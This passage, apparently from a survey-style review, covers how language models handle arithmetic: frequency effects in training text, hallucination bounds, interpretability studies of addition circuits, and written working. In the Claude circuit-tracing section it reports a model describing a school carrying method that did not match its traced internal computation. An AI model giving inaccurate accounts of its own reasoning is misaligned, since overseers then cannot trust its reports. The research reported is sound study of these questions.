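The search would have missed sums set out in columns, sums in sentences like "268 and 457 make 725", and sums with the same two numbers in the opposite order. These other forms seem unlikely to account for most of GPT-3's correct answers, because they would have to contain nearly a hundred times as many different sums as the search found. A bigger weakness is that the search looked only for copies of whole sums, and a model can depend on its training text in less direct ways.

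### Counting numbers in the Pile

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a looser dependence of this kind. GPT-3's training text is not public, so they used three similar models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two versions of GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion). EleutherAI trained all three on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so other researchers can count what is in it.

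Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile. They then gave the models 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. The first operand (a number to be multiplied or added) was below about 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first operand they averaged the model's accuracy over all fifty second operands and over five different sets of solved examples in the prompt. Their main measure is the *performance gap*, written Δ:

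Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of operands − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

If a model applied one reliable rule to every number, the gap would be close to zero.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the ten or so most common operands than for the ten or so rarest. Its accuracy was therefore at least 77.6% for the common group and at most 22.4% for the rare one. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had plenty of text containing them. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate on 24 than on the neighbouring number 23, which is less common.

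The researchers also tested conversions between units of time. For these they counted how often a number and a unit, such as "24" and "hours", occur within five words of each other.

| Task for GPT-J | Solved examples | Accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Minutes to seconds | 16 | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8% | 80.1 |
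| Years to months | 16 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0% | 0.0 |

Converting minutes to seconds always means multiplying by 60, and the prompt contained sixteen examples of it. GPT-J still did far better with numbers that people often write next to "minutes". The exception is converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

The gaps for single conversions are rough because each conversion had at most 100 questions, so each tenth had at most ten. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight solved examples to 22.1 with sixteen, while accuracy stayed at about 28%. But the gap was positive for almost every task and definition of frequency, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

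Razeghi and colleagues argue that OpenAI's search was not enough to rule out memorization. Even if a particular sum never appears in the training text, the frequency of just one of its operands there predicts whether the model will get it right.

GPT-3's answers to one pair of sums look much more like plain recall. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked it for 12345678 + 87654321, and it correctly answered 99999999. They then removed the last digit of the second number and asked for 12345678 + 8765432. The correct answer is 21111110, but GPT-3 again answered 99999999. Wang and colleagues guess that the first sum appears on many web pages and the second on few. This is only one pair of questions, but a calculation is very unlikely to produce eight nines for the second sum, even with a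 few missed carries.

### Common numbers are often easy numbers

Part of the performance gap may be unrelated to memory. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that small integers and round numbers dominate ordinary text. These numbers are also the easiest to multiply. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, and multiplying by 10 adds a zero. Several of them are probably among the ten most common numbers in the Pile, so a child still learning multiplication would show a gap too. Razeghi and colleagues write that they are "not making a causal claim" and may not have eliminated every other explanation.

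*Pythia* (2023) repeated the test on a family of EleutherAI models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved copies of each model during training, which let researchers compare each copy's accuracy with the text it had been trained on. Models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got the arithmetic right, however common the numbers were. Larger models were more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in the text, and for multiplication the gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on differences in design or training text between models. But the gap would also widen if the models learned the easy products first.

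A better test keeps the difficulty the same and changes only how common the calculation is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to either multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no common use. GPT-4 got 33% right with the common formula and none with the rare one. When the researchers chose inputs so that both formulas gave the same answers, GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the common formula and 1% with the rare one, while GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%.

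Easy numbers cannot explain these results, because the steps are nearly identical. A person who could do the first calculation could do the second.

McCoy and colleagues also asked the models to count the letters or words in a list. They picked numbers that are at least twice as common in web text as their near neighbours, and compared accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists one or two items longer or shorter. The models did much better when the right answer was a common number. In one example GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, even though 29 letters are, if anything, slightly easier to count.

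In two sorting tasks, GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two orders only when one order was mentioned much more often in web text. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

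McCoy and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training text, so they estimated frequencies from public collections of web pages. Their counts are approximate, but an error in them is unlikely to matter much when the difference is a factor of 150.

### How frequency can matter without copying

*Training coverage* means how often, and in what forms, a fact, formula or pattern appears in a model's training text. Good coverage can raise accuracy even when the text doesn't contain the answer. During training, each passage containing the number 24, whether it is about hours in a day, dozens or multiplication tables, slightly changes the model's parameters. These changes may make the model handle 24 more reliably in every calculation that includes it, even one that never appeared in the text. If so, GPT-3 could work out 268 + 457 without that sum being in its training text, and GPT-J could still do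 worse with 23 than with 24.

McCoy and colleagues found direct evidence for this by asking GPT-4 to apply the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula to numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten. This excluded 99.8% of the Celsius–Fahrenheit pairs they had found in a sample of web text, so GPT-4 could hardly have memorised the answers. Its accuracy still improved significantly when the prompt began by mentioning that the task was a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The comparison prompt began with a neutral sentence, so the extra length was not the reason. GPT-4 had learned a procedure that worked on new numbers, but it worked best in the context where the procedure normally appears in training text.

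A procedure learned from examples can also be surprisingly narrow. Wang and colleagues also trained BART, a much smaller language model than GPT-3, on additions in which both numbers and the answer had three digits. There are 320,400 such sums. According to one passage of the paper, BART got 99% of unfamiliar ones right after training on 1,600, but another passage gives 68% after 1,920. Either figure is far too high for memorization alone. Yet a version that had reached 100% on three-digit sums got only 15 of 1,500 right when at least one of the numbers had two digits, as in 50 + 170, and none of 1,500 when the answer had four digits, as in 500 + 600.

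BART had evidently not memorised the sums, nor had it learned addition as people understand it.

Experiments with other number bases also fit this middle position. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 14 is 42. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, along with unusual versions of other tasks. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary, models did reliably worse overall on the unusual versions. But *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) found that prior training on ordinary text helped a model learn 15-digit addition even in base 19, which almost nobody writes about. Models must therefore learn something about addition from ordinary text that carries over to new cases, though not perfectly.

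The most detailed evidence comes from tracing answers back to training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used an influence function, a mathematical approximation that estimates how removing a document from the training data would change the likelihood of a model's answer. Measuring this directly by retraining the model without the document would have taken far too much computation. They ranked 5 million training documents by estimated influence for each of 80 questions, half about facts and half about simple mathematics.

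For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions often showed a method, such as code or a formula for the slope of a line. Each document also tended to have a similar influence on many questions of the same type with different numbers.

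This is good evidence that models can calculate with learned procedures, but it comes mostly from calculations that worked. Ruis and colleagues chose problem types on which the models already scored at least 80%, and let them write out their working. The models are also newer than GPT-3. A model that does badly at a task may depend more on memorized answers, as GPT-3 apparently did with its eight nines.

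Later studies have also found signs of memorisation, though not all are convincing. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) retested models on sums they had got wrong inside longer answers, this time presenting each sum on its own. The models did significantly better, which the paper attributes to memorised standalone sums. But because the test included only sums that a model had already got wrong, some would have come out right on a second try in any setting.

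*Benford's Curse* (2025) looked at single digits. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. The study found a similar skew in the training text of the open OLMo models, and a stronger one in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers. When a calculation goes wrong, the model apparently tends to write a digit that is common in text.

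Accuracy also depends on how a number is written. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) compared a standard number format with five alternatives. After adjusting for number length and token count, it estimated that the odds of a correct answer in the alternative formats were between about a tenth and a third of those in the standard format. The arithmetic is the same in every format, so a likely reason is that the unusual formats are rare in the training text, though the comparison does not prove this.

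Training for reasoning reduces the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write long working before it answers. o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, including the two formulas, but a difference returned when the researchers made the sorting and code-breaking tasks harder. In one cipher test, accuracy still ranged from 47% when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence to 92% when it was a likely one. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding parts that do not use probabilities, such as modules that run Python code.

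### Facts that appear only once

No procedure can calculate a person's birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala call facts of this kind arbitrary because no rule determines them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. Nothing about the novel implies that year, so a model can learn it only from text that states it, and usually has to be trained on it repeatedly.

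Coverage in the training text therefore matters even more for facts than for sums. When McCoy and colleagues asked for the birthdays of public figures, GPT-4 got 99% right for the people mentioned most often online and 23% for those mentioned least. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 9%. All of these birthdays are on Wikipedia, so one clear statement on a well-known website was often not enough for the models to answer correctly.

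*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) works out how many errors of this kind to expect, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Suppose a text gives a birthday ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of three local councillors once each. Three of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the *singleton rate* is 30%.

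This rate also estimates how much the text leaves out. If someone removed one of the ten statements at random, there would be a 30% chance that the other nine did not mention the person it was about. Similarly, the next birthday from the same kind of source has about a 30% chance of belonging to someone the text does not mention. This method goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source well should produce birthdays for such people at about the same rate, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong because the model has no information about these people.

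For a text with *N* statements, a singleton rate *sr*, and at least *E* possible wrong answers to every question, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

*sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The second term allows for lucky guesses and the third for chance variation in the text. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, here the mismatch between the probability the model gives to its likelier statements and how often such statements occur. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each birthday and 100 million statements, the formula gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, minus *δ*. With only ten statements, the third term is above 15 and the formula gives no useful result, so the councillors only illustrate the idea.

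A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" every time, but then *δ* would be large. Basic training reduces *δ*, because a model predicts text better when its probabilities match the text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could also avoid errors by using a calculator and a fixed database of answers, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The theory therefore applies to models that imitate text well, and does not imply that false answers are inevitable in every system. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the role of calibration by making a model overconfident in facts it had learned well. The model then produced fewer false statements.

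Wrong sums need a different explanation, because every answer follows from the rules of addition. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its working, reliably counts letters. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training text, so they attribute V3's mistake to a poor method rather than missing information.

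### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Companies train models further after the initial training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

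Their proposed remedy is to announce a confidence level *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so answering makes sense only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

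The mathematics is simple and correct, but it shows only what would maximise a score. Kalai and colleagues do not report an experiment in which changing the marking made a model invent less. The argument also cannot explain GPT-3's original behaviour, because that model had only the basic training. It fits better with chatbots that still invent numbers after further training. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

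Prices are a bad case. One shop's price for one kettle may appear on a single page, so the singleton rate is probably high. Suppose it is 60% in a text with 100 million price statements, and that every product has 50 equally plausible prices. The formula then gives an error rate of at least about 54%, minus *δ*. Real prices are not equally plausible, so this is only an illustration. A model that has learned how shops set prices will do better by guessing $29.99 than $31.17. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a weaker version of the theory that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, within a fixed limit. The formula also assumes that the right answer never changes, which makes it too optimistic for prices.

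$29.99 may be the best guess and still have only a 5% chance of being right. A model should still give it under ordinary marking. With a nine-point penalty for mistakes, the same guess would lose 8.5 points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

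## Theory and studies of the model's internal workings

GPT-3 got most long sums wrong even though the questions contained every digit it needed. This is partly because a GPT model can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to write the first digit of the answer.

### A fixed number of steps

GPT models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-J, one of the open models in the frequency tests on the Pile, has 28 layers. Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of thousands of simple units called neurons, transforms the result. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

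Each token passes through the same 28 layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or the sum of two fifty-digit numbers. A longer question has more tokens, but the model processes them side by side, so none of them passes through more layers. A model that has to answer at once therefore can't spend more time on a harder sum, as a person can.

The order in which a model writes digits adds to the difficulty. A person working out 4999 + 5001 on paper starts with the units, which add up to 10, then writes 0 and carries 1. The tens and hundreds each add up to 10 with the carried 1, and the thousands are 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so the answer is 10,000. If the second number is 5000 instead, nothing carries and the answer is 9,999, so changing one digit at the far right changes every digit of the answer and its length.

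A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to choose between a 1 and a 9 at the start, although the correct choice depends only on the units column. GPT-4 writes up to three digits per token, so it has to choose between "100" and "999".

A transformer could still do long sums, because there is a shortcut. A column whose two digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to exactly 9 passes on whatever it receives. To find out whether a carry reaches the thousands in 4999 + 5001, it is enough to skip the columns to the right of the thousands that add up to 9 and check the first one that doesn't. Here that is the units column, which adds up to 10, so a carry does reach the thousands. All the columns can be classified at the same time, so the method needs few consecutive steps, and designers of computer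 chips use a version of it. A model could in principle learn it too, but ordinary text rarely explains it, and a method that ignores long runs of columns that add up to 9 still gets most sums right.

In multiplication, too, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, give the example of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319, whose square begins with a 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with a 1.

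A rough estimate usually gives the first digit of a product. Gambardella and colleagues tested multiplication in two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and in Mistral-7B. They ran each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the model's confidence in a digit by how often it appeared. For 592 × 392, which is 232,064, both Llama models gave the first digit as 2 with high confidence. They gave the last digit as 4 in only about 20% of runs, although it follows from 2 × 2.

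The pattern held for other numbers. When the larger Llama model multiplied two five-digit numbers, its average confidence in the correct digit was 86% for the first digit and 13% for the last. The researchers think the models may have rounded the numbers internally, to something like 600 × 400, which would explain the higher confidence in the first digit. However, they did not look for this rounding inside the models.

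The failure on the last digit is odder, and a lack of computing steps cannot explain it. When the prompt already contained all the other digits of the answer, the model's confidence in the last one rose from 13% to 43%, even though calculating it doesn't require them. Part of the problem may have been the length of the answer. For 592 × 392, the model most often ended the answer where the sixth digit should have been. The averages come from only ten problems for each combination of lengths.

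### Multiplication in 2023

The best-known study of how these limits affected GPT models is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Between January and May 2023, the researchers asked several models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, without giving them solved examples. ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59% on three-digit by three-digit products. Accuracy was almost perfect for the smallest numbers and close to zero for the largest. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped very little.

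Newer models have since surpassed these scores. The training experiments are more informative because they tested whether GPT-3 had just not seen enough multiplication. Dziri and colleagues trained a late version of GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Continuing for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not change its accuracy on the larger problems. Training on every problem of up to five digits by five would have required about 9 billion examples and cost about $12 million.

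They also trained a GPT-2 XL model from scratch on 90 million products, with one token for every digit, to test whether splitting numbers into uneven tokens caused the errors. The model still failed on three-digit by three-digit test problems. Uneven tokens may make multiplication harder, but splitting numbers evenly was not enough to fix it.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models pieced together fragments of calculations from their training. Their evidence is that the partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared more often in the training data when the model answered correctly. They also worked out which digits a model could get right by a shortcut. The last digits of two numbers fully determine the last digit of their product, and the first digits supply about 79% of the information about its first digit. But the last digits supply only about 10% of the information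 about the product's second-to-last digit. GPT-4 and ChatGPT learned these shortcuts, which fits ChatGPT's near misses elsewhere, where the digits at both ends were correct and the errors were in the middle.

The paper also offers a proof that errors build up. Suppose a calculation has *n* independent steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*, and that wrong steps still combine to give the right answer with probability at most *c*. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least about

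(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ),

which approaches 1 − *c* as *n* grows. The proof treats multiplication by a five-digit number as five multiplications by a single digit. If each of these fails 5% of the time and *c* is very small, about 23% of the answers will be wrong.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not fully explain the collapse. Five steps would bring accuracy down to 1% only if each step failed about 60% of the time, so the single steps must have become much less reliable as the numbers grew, which the proof does not explain. The proof also takes *ε* as given, so better training can delay the collapse until the numbers are longer. Dziri and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle do all the tasks they tested.

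### Many small rules

Dziri and colleagues could see only what the GPT models wrote, because OpenAI does not publish these models' parameters. Researchers who want to study a model's internal workings have to use one whose parameters they can obtain, or work for the company that owns it.

A model might not use a pattern found inside it, so researchers need to test for cause and effect. The usual test is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one sum and records its activations, the numbers its components produce along the way. The researcher then runs the model on a different sum and replaces one component's activation with the recorded one. If the output moves towards the first sum's answer, that component matters for the calculation.

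*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) applied this test to Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The problems covered all four basic operations, such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough for each operand and answer to fit in one token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operation sign to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the second half of the model's layers produced the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the problems, by the paper's measure.

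They then looked at single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the arithmetic, and many followed a recognisable rule. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded, for example, to an even operand or to a result with a particular remainder. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, which they call a heuristic.

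Several heuristics together can give the answer to 226 − 68, though no single one does. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 leaves about thirty candidates. Suppose another neuron favours numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third favours numbers below 165. When the scores are added, 158 has the highest total. The model never works column by column, subtracting the units and borrowing from the tens.

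To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems the heuristic applied to, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did far more damage than switching off the same number from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true of copies of the model saved much earlier in training, so the heuristics had apparently not replaced a better method.

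When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, its heuristic neurons gave the correct answer a smaller total boost than when it got a problem right. Some of them failed to respond when they should have or raised the correct answer's score too little. A shortage of heuristics did not explain the errors, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right. The difference in boost was slight, so it only partly explains the errors.

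### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found a much more orderly mechanism. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models' activations for a number *a* follow a pattern with two ingredients. One grows in a straight line with *a*. The other is a set of circles, on which *a* has the coordinates

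cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*),

with *T* equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with *T* = 10, the position returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit. The circle with *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

Circles make addition easy because adding numbers becomes adding angles. On the circle for last digits, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The line and the larger circle distinguish 12 from 2 and 22. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small models.

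"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers, each of which the model represents as a helix. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into a score for each possible answer.

To test cause and effect, the researchers used a variation on activation patching, inserting values calculated from the helix formula instead of the recorded activations for a number. At the best layer, the recorded activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone did not explain the result.

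This is strong evidence that the helix carries most of the information these models use for short sums. The helix worked less well for other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5 with the remainder dropped, where a general statistical summary of the activations did better. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may also represent numbers in ways that a helix does not capture.

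### 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing to study one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces parts of the model with an approximate copy built from features, which are patterns of activity that a person can often interpret, and maps how the features affect one another. The researchers check a map by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

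"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, it has to be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The model never needs to carry a 1. This also suggests how it could go wrong, since an estimate that was a little too high or too low would give 105 or 85, with the correct last digit.

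When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method people learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries to the tens. That explanation is common in its training text, but it isn't what the researchers had found inside the model. Wolfram had suspected the same of ChatGPT's account of its integral, and in Claude's case there was evidence from inside the model. Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens in the model, so Claude might also have used steps that the tracing missed. It is still unsafe to assume that a model's account of how it did a calculation is accurate.

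### Digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) asked whether models handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. Their main tests used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which read and write a three-digit number as one token, so nothing in their input separates the digits.

Researchers first looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, whatever the other columns contained. They then copied the activity of those neurons from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the neurons for the units control only the units, copying their activity from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 578 to 573.

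In Llama 3 8B, interventions on the units digit made the intended answer the model's top choice in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were between 7.5% and 33.5%. When the answer changed, the other digits usually stayed the same, which is good evidence that the model processes the digits partly separately. But the groups of neurons took up about 60% of an average layer in Llama 3 8B, so this mechanism is much less compact than the few hundred neurons in the study of heuristics.

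These sums had no carries. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put it into 347 + 231, which equals 578. If the units neurons also controlled the carry, the answer would have become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the model changed the last digit without carrying the 1. It presumably handles carries somewhere else, but the study did not find where.

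The most direct link to 4999 + 5001 comes from their results for Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. While the model was preparing the hundreds digit of an answer, many neurons responded to the hundreds, a smaller group responded to the tens for a few layers, and none responded to the units. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that models check only one digit ahead for a carry. This is enough for most sums, but it fails whenever the next column adds to 9, because the carry then depends on a column further to the right. The near-miss carry errors made by the best models of 2025 may have a similar cause, though nobody has traced them inside those models.

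### How far the accounts agree

The four accounts conflict on whether the models use a coherent algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found none, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described one in two of the same models. Some of this conflict is a difference in description. A neuron that responds to even results is doing something similar to the circle with *T* = 2, and one that responds to a range of results is tracking position along the line. In a small exploratory analysis, Baeumel and colleagues found that the neurons in their digit groups often followed heuristics too. For instance, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

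The accounts still disagree about what kind of method the parts form. A helix and the rough path in Claude both represent the size of the whole number, whereas separate groups for separate digits do not need it. Nikankin and colleagues expect their mixture of rules to fail in places where a real algorithm would not, and newer evidence on a different task supports them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were close. In one Qwen3 model, two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76% of the variation in its preferences on these close cases, while the true difference between the quantities explained 2%. Changing the model's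 internal values for the two cues also shifted its answers.

None of these studies examined GPT-3. GPT-J, probably the closest model to it, is about thirty times smaller. The work on addition focused on short numbers and mostly on problems the models got right, so it is better evidence of how models solve 36 + 59 than of why GPT-3 failed at five-digit addition.

Two other studies compared numbers of different lengths. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) used activation patching on Gemma-2-2b for every combination of operands from one to eight digits. Different attention heads were important when the numbers had equal lengths, when only one had a single digit, and in the remaining cases. A single general method for addition should not need different heads for these cases. However, Sun and colleagues patched only the attention heads, assuming that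 MLPs mainly store facts, while the other studies found that MLPs do most of the arithmetic. Sun and colleagues may therefore have seen changes in how the model collects the digits rather than in how it adds them.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums contain every combination of two digits with or without a carry, so a model that had learned to add column by column would have had everything it needed to add longer numbers. The basic model got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but fewer than one in a thousand when the same sums were written with one more leading zero, as in 049+007=0056.

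Further training on the longer format raised this to 44%, but the model still got almost no real three-digit sums right. One reason was that the hundreds digit in its training answers had always been 0 or 1. In a related version of the model, Shintani found that this position worked as a carry marker rather than an ordinary digit. These models had only one layer, so GPT-3 may not go through the same sequence of failures. They show that a GPT can learn every rule for single columns and still be unable to apply them to a longer number.

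### Written working

If a model has too few steps before its first digit, one remedy is to let it write out intermediate work first, which researchers call chain of thought. For 4999 + 5001, the model might write that 9 + 1 is 10, so the units digit is 0 and 1 carries, then do the same for the tens, and so on. Each line requires adding only two digits and any carry already written down. The model then writes the final answer by putting the four results in order.

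Writing out the steps gives the model a memory, because it can read each intermediate result back instead of keeping it in its activations. It also adds computation, because every new token goes through the whole stack and can use the tokens before it. Forty tokens of working give GPT-J forty passes through its 28 layers, or 1,120 layers in sequence. The model can write more for a longer sum, so the amount of computation is no longer fixed.

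Writing out the working doesn't make the individual steps reliable. In *Faith and Fate*, showing GPT-4 examples with full working raised its accuracy for most sizes of multiplication, but accuracy still fell to zero as the numbers grew. Most wrong intermediate results came from correct operations on numbers that were already wrong, so early errors carried through to later steps. In the same paper, GPT-3 trained on written working for multiplications of up to three digits by two was almost perfect on those sizes but failed on larger ones.

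The model's answers did not always come from its working. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size outside the training set, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working with at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of these products.

Later models had much more training in writing out their steps at length. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest settings for thinking, the working a model does before its visible reply. The questions came from Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The test included both numbers of ordinary length and longer ones.

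| Gemini 3 | Minimal thinking | High thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary lengths | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy, longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Average tokens per request | 293 | 6,247 |

With high thinking, Gemini did almost as well on long numbers as on ordinary ones, as the theory predicts. The gain on long numbers was also about three times as large for tasks that need a procedure, such as arithmetic, as for tasks like comparing numbers or converting formats. But high thinking used 21.3 times as many tokens, and accuracy on the ordinary problems fell by six points. The survey attributes the drop to overthinking, in which extra steps add chances for mistakes.

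The evaluation has serious weaknesses. It doesn't give the number of questions or the length at which a number counts as long. Gemini's visible replies averaged 169 tokens with minimal thinking and 38 with high thinking, so the minimal-thinking replies probably included some written working. The comparison may therefore understate how much working helps.

In the same evaluation, Gemini with minimal thinking scored only 26.4% on school-level word problems. This is hard to believe, since the survey itself reports that leading models score above 95% on the problem set these were adapted from. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the main version but 85.5% on a version made harder by an extra clause. Perhaps the marking program missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, the six-point fall on ordinary numbers could have the same cause, and it is weak evidence for overthinking. The gain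 of more than 21 points on long numbers is harder to explain this way.

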